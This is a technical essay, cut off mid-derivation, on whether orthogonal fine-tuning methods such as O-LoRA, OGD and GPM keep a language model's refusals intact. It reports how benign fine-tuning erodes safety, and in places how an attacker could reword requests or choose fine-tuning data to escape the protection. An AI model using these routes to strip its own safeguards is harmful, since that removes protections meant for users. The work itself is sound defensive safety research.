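# Does Orthogonality in Weight Space Guarantee Independence of Learned Behaviors?

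## What orthogonal updates and independent behaviors are

A language model is a neural network that computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it first to predict text, then to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Many users then train the finished model a little further on their own data, for example to tutor schoolchildren or write code in a house style. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the same weights that hold the safety training. A popular way to protect the safety training is to let fine-tuning move the weights only in directions that are orthogonal, or at right angles, to the directions that matter for safety. Whether this protects anything depends a good deal on which things are orthogonal to each other.

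Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed the need for some protection in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca data, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

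Newer models show the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues found that 84 of 138 fine-tuning runs on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended on the data. Alpaca weakened refusals in every model they tried, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did so in only one. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, whereas the same model kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' runs. Presumably the training recipe or the safety test accounts for the difference.

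### Weights, gradients and projections

Each layer of a network receives a vector $h$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, and passes the product $Wh$ through further operations to the next layer. The vectors passed between layers are the network's activations. They vary with the prompt, while the weights change only when the model is trained. A point in weight space is one setting of all the weights, so this space has billions of dimensions. A point in activation space is the vector that one layer produces for one input, typically a few thousand numbers long. An update is a movement in weight space, equal to the weights after training minus the weights before, for either one step or a whole run.

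Training uses gradients to update a model's weights. A gradient is a vector that lists how fast some quantity changes when each weight changes slightly, and it points in the direction in which the quantity grows fastest. Usually the quantity is the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, and each step moves the weights a short way against the loss gradient. One can also take the gradient of the model's output, such as the score it assigns to a particular next word. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) emphasizes the difference between these two gradients. The loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the remaining error, so it nearly vanishes on examples that the model already gets right, even where a small change in the weights would alter the output.

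Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The cheaper method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leaves the original matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has as many rows as $W_0$ but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and as many columns as $W_0$. The rank $r$ is small. For example, a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 have 98,304 between them. Such an addition is called a LoRA adapter. Because adapters are small and detachable, developers keep many of them for one base model and sometimes merge several. Much of the interest in keeping adapters from interfering with one another comes from this practice.

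Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. The inner product is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the same rule works for two matrices of equal shape. Projection uses the inner product to split a vector into a part along a given direction and a part orthogonal to it. Suppose a network had only two weights, the new task's loss gradient were $g = (3, 1)$, and the direction to protect were $v = (1, 1)$. The inner product of $g$ and $v$ is 4, and that of $v$ with itself is 2, so the part of $g$ along $v$ is $\tfrac{4}{2}v = (2, 2)$. Subtracting this part from $g$ leaves $(1, -1)$, which is orthogonal to $v$.

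A projection method discards $(2, 2)$ and steps against the remainder, $(1, -1)$. The step still helps with the new task because the inner product of $(1, -1)$ with $g$ is 2, which is positive. Farajtabar and colleagues prove that, for any number of protected directions, a short step against the remainder never increases the new loss, though the step makes no progress if the remainder is zero. Projection also slows learning. In the example, the projected step lowers the new loss only a fifth as much as the unprojected step would at the same learning rate.

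### Four meanings of orthogonality

Researchers use the word for at least four relations, and a guarantee for one of them need not carry over to the others.

| Sense | What is at right angles | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Two weight updates | $\langle \Delta W_{\text{old}}, \Delta W_{\text{new}} \rangle = 0$ |
| (b) | The new update and the gradients of the old behavior | $\langle \nabla_W f_j(x), \Delta W_{\text{new}} \rangle = 0$ for every old prompt $x$ and every output $f_j$ |
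| (c) | The new update and the old behavior's inputs to a layer | $\Delta W_{\text{new}}\, h = 0$ for every activation vector $h$ that an old prompt sends into the layer |
| (d) | Two feature directions in activation space | $\langle v_{\text{old}}, v_{\text{new}} \rangle = 0$ |

Sense (a) is the easiest to arrange because it requires only the two updates and no data. In *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduce O-LoRA, which trains one adapter per task and penalizes overlap between the new adapter's subspace and the earlier ones. *LoRI* (2025) gets approximate orthogonality with little extra effort by fixing one factor of every adapter at random values. But in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enforced strict orthogonality between image-generation adapters and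 did not get the clean separation of concepts that earlier work had assumed.

In sense (b), an update is orthogonal to gradients that measure the old behavior. An output's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, so a small step orthogonal to it leaves the output unchanged to first order, meaning that any remaining change shrinks with the square of the step size. Farajtabar and colleagues store output gradients from the old task and project them out of every later step. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies the idea to language models, treating safety as the new behavior and general ability as the old one. Its method removes from each safety-training step the components along gradients computed on general-ability data, so that the model loses less of its general ability. These are loss gradients, which give a weaker safeguard than output gradients because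 individual answers can change while the loss on a reference batch stays the same.

Under sense (c), multiplying the new update by an old input gives zero. This means the old inputs lie in the update's null space, though the literature more often describes the update as lying in the null space of the stored inputs. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, record a layer's activations on the old task, find the few directions that account for most of them, and remove those directions from later gradients. Exact zeros are rarely possible because real activations spread a little into almost every direction. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, therefore require only that the squared length of $\Delta W_{\text{new}}h$ stay below a chosen tolerance.

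For a single layer, sense (c) implies sense (b). Saha and colleagues show that the loss gradient for a layer's weights on one example is a product $\delta h^{\top}$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the signal passed back from later layers. The inner product of this gradient with an update is $\delta^{\top} \Delta W_{\text{new}}\, h$, which is zero whenever $\Delta W_{\text{new}}\, h$ is zero. Sense (b) does not imply (c), because an update can change a layer's output without affecting anything after that layer.

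A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how little (a) has in common with either. Let

$$\Delta W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two updates have no nonzero entry in common, so their inner product is zero and (a) holds. But on the old input $(1, 0)$, the new update adds $(0, 1)$ to the layer's output, a change as large as the one the old update made. Both updates act on the same input coordinate but change different output coordinates. If the new update's nonzero entries were in the right-hand column instead, it would give zero on $(1, 0)$, and (a), (b) and (c) would all hold.

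Writers still switch between these senses, sometimes openly. Wang and colleagues want new updates to be orthogonal to the old tasks' gradients, which is (b), but storing those gradients is impractical for a large model. They hypothesize that the old adapters' subspaces can stand in for the gradients, so they enforce (a) instead. An appendix to *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) compares this method with a rival, InfLoRA, which chooses one factor of the new adapter to be orthogonal to the old tasks' gradients themselves. Both methods keep adapters "orthogonal", but they can permit quite different updates.

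Sense (d) concerns activations instead of weights. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. They often estimate the refusal direction as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Projecting this direction out of the activations can make a model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) concludes from experiments on refusal that "orthogonality alone does not imply independence under intervention", meaning that an intervention along one direction can also affect what lies at right angles to it.

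A space of $n$ dimensions holds at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but networks appear to represent more than $n$ features. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The features' directions cannot all be orthogonal, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition to the definition of superposition: some single decoding procedure can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

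### Independence as a property of outputs

Behavioral independence is a claim about what the model produces. Write $f(x; \theta)$ for the output on prompt $x$ with weights $\theta$, let $\theta$ already include the safety training, and let $\tau$ be the whole update from a later fine-tuning run. The old behavior is independent of the new one if

$$f(x; \theta + \tau) = f(x; \theta) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D_{\text{old}},$$

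where $D_{\text{old}}$ is the set of inputs on which the old behavior matters. For refusals, that set is the harmful requests. Angles do not enter into the definition at all.

The formula is based on weight disentanglement, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) introduced in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. In their version, each of several updates has its own set of inputs, and scaling one update up or down doesn't change the outputs on the others' inputs. For two tasks, they measure departures from this ideal by counting how often the combined model's predictions differ from those of a model with only the relevant update. In CLIP, a model that links images to text, they found few disagreements close to the original weights and more when they scaled the updates beyond their original size. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it can hold for a small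 update but fail for a larger one in the same direction.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, partly answer which of the four geometric conditions comes nearest to this definition. They assume that the network is linear around its starting point, so its outputs change in proportion to the change in its weights. Independence on the old inputs is then equivalent to a zero inner product between the new update and the output gradients on those inputs. This is condition (b), and it does not involve (a). But the assumption is strong. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested it on CLIP, the linear approximation performed clearly worse than the real fine-tuned model, so the equivalence is not safe to use for at least some ordinary fine-tuning.

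In this definition, the choices of $D_{\text{old}}$ and of what counts as an output matter more for refusals than for image classifiers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues assume that the tasks' inputs do not overlap, which is reasonable for house numbers and satellite photographs. But a request for malicious code looks much like the requests in a programming dataset, and nobody can list in advance every phrasing that a model ought to refuse. Almost any update slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word, so requiring outputs to be exactly equal is too strict in practice. A developer may care only that the model still refuses, which it can do even when those probabilities change a fair amount.

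### Why the remedy looks plausible

The case for orthogonal updates is appealing largely because two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide, has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. With a billion weights, that is roughly 0.00003, or within two thousandths of a degree of a right angle. If safety depends on a small number of directions, an update from training on something unrelated should be nearly orthogonal to almost all of them, and a projection would only have to remove a tiny overlap. Random directions overlap more in activation space, which has far fewer dimensions. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the typical cosine is about 0.016, some five hundred times larger, and many small overlaps can add up.

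*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents this argument, with a theorem for random directions, and calls it "false reassurance". The measurements support that criticism in one respect. If fine-tuning updates behaved like random directions, fine-tuning on Alpaca would have left refusals intact without any projection. A fine-tuning update comes from gradients that pass through the same layers, and depend on many of the same activations, as the behavior it may damage, so it is not a random direction. Deliberately making the update orthogonal could still protect the behavior, but that requires a separate argument. The argument has to show which of (a) to (d), under which conditions on the size of the update and the range of inputs, implies that $f(x; \theta + \tau) = f(x; \theta)$ for every $x$ in $D_{\text{old}}$.

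## What orthogonal continual-learning methods can prove

Most proofs about orthogonal updates come from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (Peng and Vidal, 2025) traces the idea to 1960, when Widrow and Hoff proposed a single-layer network whose training rule corrects the error on the current example while disturbing earlier responses as little as possible. In this section, the old task stands for safety training and the new task for a later fine-tuning run.

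### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD), the method of Farajtabar and colleagues, starts from the weights $\theta_A$ that the network has after learning the old task, and proceeds in three steps.

1. For a sample of old examples $x$, compute the output gradients $\nabla_\theta f_j(x; \theta_A)$. In a classifier, $f_j$ is the score for class $j$, so $n$ examples and $c$ classes give up to $nc$ gradients, each as long as the full list of weights.
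2. Replace these gradients with mutually orthogonal vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that span the same space. The Gram–Schmidt procedure does this by subtracting from each gradient its parts along the vectors before it. Without this step, removing the part of an update along one gradient could put back some of the part along another.
3. At each step on the new task, compute the loss gradient $g$, remove its part along every $v_i$, and move against what remains:

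$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{\langle g, v_i\rangle}{\langle v_i, v_i\rangle}\, v_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

A Taylor expansion around $\theta_A$ gives the effect of the first such step on an old output:

$$f_j(x; \theta_A - \eta \tilde g) = f_j(x; \theta_A) - \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta f_j(x;\theta_A), \tilde g\rangle + O(\eta^2 \lVert \tilde g\rVert^2).$$

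The stored gradient is a combination of the $v_i$, and $\tilde g$ is orthogonal to all of them, so the middle term is zero, but the last term remains.

This covers only one step. After that step, the weights are no longer $\theta_A$ and the output gradients have changed, but OGD keeps projecting against the stored gradients because the old data are no longer available. Farajtabar and colleagues justify this by assuming that the gradients stay nearly constant near $\theta_A$. Suppose a model has two weights and the output $f = w_1 + w_2^2$. At the origin its gradient is $(1, 0)$, so OGD permits any movement along $w_2$. A single step of 0.1 changes $f$ by only 0.01, but ten such steps in the same direction change it by 1. In Farajtabar and colleagues' experiments, large learning rates degraded OGD.

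To save storage, they kept only 200 gradients per task, each the gradient of the correct class's score for one example. The other scores can still change, and since a classifier picks the highest-scoring class, one of them could overtake the protected score without violating the constraint. In their tests, however, this shortcut slightly outperformed the other variants.

Their first benchmark was a series of tasks made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. After five tasks, a small network trained with OGD classified 79.5% of the first task's digits correctly, compared with 60.6% with ordinary training and 93.2% when it learned all the tasks together. OGD closed about 58% of the gap between ordinary training and learning the tasks together.

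### When first order is enough

The first-order argument becomes exact if the output is linear in the weights, because there are then no higher-order terms. Very wide networks come close to this. The more weights a network has, the less each one needs to move to fit the data, and the less the output gradients change along the way. In the limit of infinite width, for suitable losses, the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the starting weights $\theta_0$:

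$$f(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\, \theta - \theta_0\rangle.$$

Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel is the inner product of the output gradients at two inputs, which measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. In this regime the kernel stays fixed during training.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that OGD does not forget in this regime. If OGD has stored the gradient for a training example, the network's output on that example stays the same from the end of its own task through any number of later tasks. This is because the gradient never changes, and an update changes the output only through its inner product with that gradient. Every later update is orthogonal to the stored gradient, so the inner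 product is zero however large the update is.

The theorem covers only the stored training examples, so covering a whole dataset requires storing all of it. The gradient of an old input that is not in memory can be split into a part within the span of the stored gradients and a remainder $r(x)$. A later update $\tau$ changes the output by $\langle r(x), \tau\rangle$, which is at most $\lVert r(x)\rVert\,\lVert\tau\rVert$. A new phrasing of a stored request is therefore safe to the extent that its gradient is close to a linear combination of stored gradients. Bennani and colleagues also bound the expected error on fresh examples of the old tasks. Their bound for ordinary training has a forgetting term that the bound for OGD lacks, but both bounds grow as the tasks become less alike. A model with low expected error can still give a bad answer to a particular harmful request.

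The theorem applies in practice to the extent that the gradients stay constant. Bennani and colleagues found that changes in the kernel during training made OGD less robust to forgetting in networks that were not overparameterized. The linear approximation also fell short in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' tests on CLIP. The theorem describes an idealized language model, and someone would have to measure how closely a real one matches it.

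### Projecting out a layer's inputs

Another way to avoid the Taylor expansion is to use linearity. In a linear model with output $w^\top x$, the gradient of the output with respect to $w$ is $x$, so a step of any length orthogonal to $x$ leaves the output on $x$ exactly unchanged. A deep network is not linear in all its weights at once, but each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and so is linear in its own weights. Orthogonal Weight Modulation (OWM) and Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) use this linearity by projecting separately in each layer.

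OWM, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2018 (some papers write "Modification"), multiplies each layer's gradient by a projector matrix $P$ that removes the directions of old inputs. According to Saha and colleagues, it recomputes this matrix at each training step with a recursive least-squares rule. In the exact version that Peng and Vidal derive, $P$ starts as the identity matrix, and each input $h$ that adds a new direction changes it to

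$$P - \frac{P h h^\top P}{h^\top P h}.$$

The projector $P$ satisfies $Ph = 0$ for every input $h$ that has gone into it. If $G$ is the layer's loss gradient, the permitted update is $\Delta W = -\eta\, G P$, so $\Delta W h = 0$ for all of these inputs. The method must store a square matrix for each layer but no old examples.

After training on the old task ends, GPM runs a sample of old examples through the network and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $R$. A singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in $R$ by how much of its total squared length they account for. GPM keeps the fewest top directions that together reach a chosen share of the total. These directions become the columns of a matrix $M$, and GPM replaces every later gradient $G$ with $G - G M M^\top$. After the next task, it removes the part of the new activations that lies in the span of $M$'s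 columns, then adds the top remaining directions to $M$.

GPM needs much less memory than OGD. For a square layer with 4,096 inputs, OGD stores about 16.8 million numbers for each output gradient, while GPM stores 4,096 for each direction. Saha and colleagues also point out that GPM can use larger learning rates because it does not rely on stored gradients staying accurate. They reported that GPM's accuracy on several series of image-classification tasks was comparable to or better than that of the leading methods of the time.

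The theorem behind these methods concerns full projection, which leaves out no direction of the old inputs. Let $h^{(\ell-1)}(x)$ be the vector that old input $x$ sent into layer $\ell$ before the update, and suppose that

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)}\, h^{(\ell-1)}(x) = 0 \quad \text{at every layer } \ell.$$

The first layer receives the same input $x$ as before, and its update gives zero on $x$, so its output is unchanged. Any fixed nonlinear function of that output is also unchanged. The second layer therefore receives its old input, on which its own update gives zero, and so on to the final output. Peng and Vidal prove this for a sequence of projected gradient steps, and Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, proves it for any update that meets the condition. The equality is exact and holds for updates of any size.

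The condition must hold at every layer. If one layer's update violates it, later layers receive new vectors, and their updates may not give zero on those. The argument extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models, if every changed matrix meets the condition at every token and fine-tuning leaves the biases and normalization weights unchanged. The operations between the matrices, including attention, then produce the same outputs because their inputs are the same. For a refusal, the protected vectors must also include those from the words of the refusal itself, because each generated word becomes part of the input for the next, and protecting the request alone would preserve only the first word or so.

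### What the exact guarantee costs

Full projection can stop a layer from learning. Peng and Vidal observe that, after enough tasks, the stored activations often span the layer's whole input space, which makes the projector zero. This could happen quickly in a language model. A layer with 4,096 inputs has no free direction left after 4,096 linearly independent activation vectors. Each token supplies one vector, so forty prompts of 110 tokens could be enough.

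The usual remedy, used in GPM, is to protect only the top directions. Peng and Vidal's theorem no longer holds for this low-rank version, as they note, but a weaker bound does. If the protected directions account for 95% of the total squared length of the stored activations, the unprotected directions account for the other 5%. An update that acts only on the unprotected directions and stretches no vector by more than a factor $s$ changes the layer's outputs on those activations by a total squared amount of at most $0.05\,s^2$ times the activations' total squared length.

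But this limits only the sum over inputs, and the change on a few of them can be large. Suppose that all stored activations have equal length, and that one in a hundred comes from an unusual kind of harmful request and points in a direction the others don't share. That direction accounts for 1% of the total. A 95% threshold can omit it, and the projection then doesn't limit the change on those requests. Choosing directions by their share of the total favors common inputs, but rare ones may matter more for safety.

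Preserving the old task also doesn't guarantee that the network can learn the new one. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) shows that for linear regression, OGD, OWM and GPM all take the same form, differing mainly in how they approximate and store the projection. All three assume that some setting of the weights solves every task. Suppose instead that the old task requires $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and the new one requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, so no weights satisfy both. Both loss gradients lie along $(1, 1)$, so the projection removes the entire new gradient and the weights don't change. This is desirable if the new data would teach a model to help with harmful requests, but the projection also blocks learning from harmless data that happen to need the same directions.

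### The forgetting floor

If exact orthogonality is too expensive, how much protection does an approximate version give? Cosentino answers this for a linear space $S$ of permitted updates. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of output gradients for an old input $x$, so that $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$ is the first-order change in the outputs, and define

$$\varepsilon(S) = \max_{\Delta\theta \in S,\ \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert = 1} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert J(x)\,\Delta\theta\rVert^2}.$$

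This is the largest root-mean-square change that an update of length 1 within $S$ can make to the old outputs, to first order. It is zero when every update in $S$ satisfies sense (b) on all the old inputs. Cosentino proves that whenever it is positive, $S$ contains an update of small length $\rho$ that raises the average loss on the old task by at least

$$c\,\rho^2\,\varepsilon(S)^2,$$

up to an error of order $\rho^3$, where $c$ is a positive constant.

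The proof uses the direction in $S$ that changes the old outputs most. Since training on the old task has nearly converged, the slope of the old loss is close to zero, and its curvature determines how fast the loss rises. Cosentino assumes that this curvature is at least a fixed multiple of the mean squared output change, and the lower bound follows. Halving $\varepsilon(S)$ cuts the bound to a quarter, but only $\varepsilon(S) = 0$ makes it zero.

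This is a lower bound on the worst-case damage. At least one permitted direction is damaging, but training on a particular dataset may never move the weights in or near that direction. An adversary who chooses the fine-tuning data might look for it, so the worst case matters to any company that lets strangers fine-tune its models.

Cosentino also derives an upper bound of the same form, under which a small $\varepsilon(S)$ would ensure little forgetting. This bound is less well supported because its derivation drops part of the curvature. On a small MNIST network, the part it keeps had a median size of only 0.3% of the total along ordinary directions and 5% along the directions that PLATE permits. The bound is more useful for designing adapters than for guaranteeing that any particular adapter will forget little.

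### Making adapters orthogonal to each other

O-LoRA compares the output-side factor of the new adapter with those of earlier adapters, without using gradients or activations from earlier tasks. This factor is easy to misidentify because papers name the two factors in opposite ways. Hu and colleagues write a LoRA update as $BA$, where $A$ acts on the layer's input and $B$ maps the result to the output. Wang and colleagues write it as $AB$, so their $A$ is the output-side factor. Their penalty is the sum of the squared entries of $A_i^\top A_t$ for each earlier task $i$ and the new task $t$. Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, restate the same constraint in Hu and colleagues' notation as $B_i^\top B_t = 0$. Applying the penalty to Hu and colleagues' $A$ would constrain the input side instead.

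Training pushes the penalty toward zero but may not reach it. If the penalty does reach zero, the two updates have a zero inner product, so sense (a) holds. Anything the new adapter adds to the layer's output is also orthogonal to anything the old adapter adds. But on an old input $h$, the new adapter still adds $B_t A_t h$, and the constraint doesn't force this term to be zero. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025) identifies this term as a possible source of forgetting in methods that add new adapters to old ones.

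The pair of two-by-two matrices from the introduction shows how much damage the term can do. Write $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$, set the base weights to zero, and let

$$\Delta W_{\text{old}} = e_1 e_1^\top, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{new}} = e_2 e_1^\top.$$

On the input $e_1$, the new update changes the layer's output from $e_1$ to $e_1 + e_2$. Suppose the next layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, and the model refuses when the result is above one half. The update lowers the result from 1 to 0, so the model no longer refuses.

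The output-side factors in this example are $e_1$ and $e_2$, so O-LoRA's penalty is zero. N-LoRA, a successor that Cao and Wu describe, sets a stricter condition under which no matrix entry may be nonzero in both updates. The example satisfies this condition too. However, requiring $\Delta W_{\text{new}}\, e_1 = 0$ would have ruled out the new update.

Constraining the input side instead is not enough either. Let the new update be $e_1 e_2^\top$, which responds only to the second input coordinate, while the old update responds only to the first. The new update gives zero on $e_1$, so an old behavior confined to that input would not change. But if the old behavior also matters on the input $(1, 1)$, the old update produces $(1, 0)$ there and the new one adds another $(1, 0)$, so the next layer's result goes from 1 to 2. An old input can have components that the old update ignores, and a new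 update can respond to them. To protect the old behavior, the new update must be orthogonal to the old inputs themselves, which an adapter does not record.

A condition on the output side can provide a guarantee if it accounts for how the rest of the network uses the output. Peng and Risteski (2022), in *Continual learning*, study a model that computes shared features $Wx$ and then applies a separate linear classifier $v_j$ for each task, which it never revises. Their algorithm changes $W$ only in directions orthogonal to both the rows and the columns of the features learned so far. The column condition gives $v_j^\top \Delta W = 0$ for the classifiers that came with the earlier features, so their predictions stay the same on every input, stored or not. The $(1, -1)$ example does not meet this condition because the product there is $-e_1^\top$.

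This depends on the features being linear. For nonlinear features, Peng and Risteski construct a series of tasks on which no algorithm can, with probability at least one half, keep its error below 0.1% on every task, even though a small convolutional network can represent features that work perfectly for all of them. The learner has to fix its classifier for an early task before seeing the later ones, and it may choose one that is incompatible with any features that work for all the tasks. The result might not apply to a method that freezes less, but it shows that preserving old behavior and learning new behavior can conflict even when a joint solution exists.

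### How the missing guarantee shows up in experiments

In O-LoRA's original benchmarks, Wang and colleagues trained the language model T5-large on a standard series of text-classification tasks. They reported an average final accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 66.4% for separate adapters without the orthogonality penalty and 80.0% for training on all tasks together. On a series of fifteen tasks, the figures were 69.6%, 61.2% and 76.5%. Cao and Wu have since reached 79.6% on the shorter series with a method that multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. The penalty evidently helped on these tasks, but average accuracy is a poor guide to whether any particular behavior survived.

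Cosentino tested the input and output sides separately. PLATE, Cosentino's adapter method, has no access to old data, so it estimates the old input directions from the frozen weights and confines the adapter to input directions on which those weights act weakly. On the output side, it changes only neurons that largely duplicate others. After learning the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, a small network lost 0.20% of its accuracy on the first set. Choosing the input directions badly or at random raised the loss to between 1.5% and 2.4%, with the same number of trainable weights, while doing the same with the output neurons left it at about 0.19%. This result would be expected if protection comes from $\Delta W h$ being small.

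In the same paper, O-LoRA caused more forgetting than plain LoRA on the digits. Cosentino also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Middle English and measured forgetting on Wikipedia text, where O-LoRA caused 10 to 100 times as much as plain LoRA. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to O-LoRA because the old task was in the full weights, so there was no earlier adapter to be orthogonal to. However, safety training is usually in the full weights too.

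Liang and Li add an input-side condition to adapters differently. They multiply each new adapter's output by a gate, a small network that maps the prompt to a number between 0 and 1. The gate starts at exactly 0 on old inputs, and every update to one of its layers is orthogonal to the old inputs to that layer. By the same layer-by-layer argument as for full projection, the gate stays at 0 on old inputs, so the new adapter contributes nothing there, whatever it has learned. In practice they compute the old directions with GPM, so the gate's output on old inputs is again only approximately 0.

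### Which inputs the guarantees cover

Orthogonality in sense (a) does not guarantee that outputs are preserved on any input, even the examples the old adapter was trained on. Sense (b) preserves outputs on the examples whose output gradients the method has stored. This protection holds to first order in general, and exactly if the model stays linear in its weights over the whole update. Sense (c), if it holds at every layer, preserves outputs exactly, for updates of any size, on the stored inputs and on any other input whose activations lie within the protected span at every layer.

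Refusals are difficult to preserve on inputs that nobody stored. A reworded request may contain only familiar tokens, so the first layer receives nothing new. But attention mixes the tokens differently, and the vectors deeper in the network can have a part $h_\perp$ outside the protected span, which changes the layer's output by $\Delta W h_\perp$. Attackers who disguise harmful requests have an incentive to look for wordings that make this part large. A developer can shrink it by storing activations from a larger and more varied set of requests, but fine-tuning can no longer use any direction added to the protected span.

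## Why an update that starts orthogonal can drift into safety-relevant directions

Gradient descent recomputes its direction at every step, so a fine-tuning run that starts orthogonal to the safety-relevant directions may not stay orthogonal. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that this drift explains much of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on harmless data. On their account, the first steps can avoid the safety-relevant directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path toward them.

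### Sensitive directions and random ones

Springer and colleagues identify the sensitive directions with the Fisher information matrix. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\right],$$

where the average runs over prompts that call for a safety skill, such as refusing, and over the model's own answers to them. A small movement $\Delta\theta$ changes the distribution of answers by about $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$. The unit here is KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If this expression is zero, the update is orthogonal to the gradients of those answers' log-probabilities, which is sense (b).

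The paper assumes that the aligned model already answers ideally, so it counts the whole divergence as lost safety, even if the model only rewords its refusals. The eigenvectors of $F$ are mutually orthogonal, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity along its eigenvector. The sensitivity subspace $M$ is the span of the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

The theorem for random directions concerns a step of length $\eta$ whose direction is equally likely to be any of those in an $n$-dimensional weight space. A random unit vector has an average squared component of $1/n$ along every axis, so the expected safety loss is, to leading order,

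$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose a model has a billion weights and ten sensitive directions with eigenvalue 100, and the other eigenvalues are zero. A movement of length 1 along a sensitive direction costs 50, while a random movement of the same length costs 0.0000005 on average.

Fine-tuning steps, however, are far from random. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.89 between consecutive updates. If every pair among 100 equal steps were that similar, the weights would end up about 94 step lengths from where they started, compared with about 10 for random steps. This persistence lets any small, steady overlap with safety-relevant directions accumulate, though it doesn't imply that the steps point toward those directions.

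### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues analyze a path instead of a random step. Let $\theta^*$ be the aligned weights, $g(\theta)$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and $P$ the projection onto $M$. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts.

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
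2. Initial orthogonality: $\lVert P g(\theta^*)\rVert \le \varepsilon$, so the first step has almost no component in $M$.
3. Curvature coupling: $\lVert F^{1/2} P\, \nabla g(\theta^*)\, g(\theta^*) \rVert \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

The product $\nabla g\, g$ in the third part is the rate at which the gradient $g$ changes as the weights move along $g$. It depends on the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and it can point into $M$ even if $g$ doesn't.

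The proof treats training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Time $t$ then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Near the start, the path is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g(\theta^*) + \frac{t^2}{2}\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*) + O(t^3).$$

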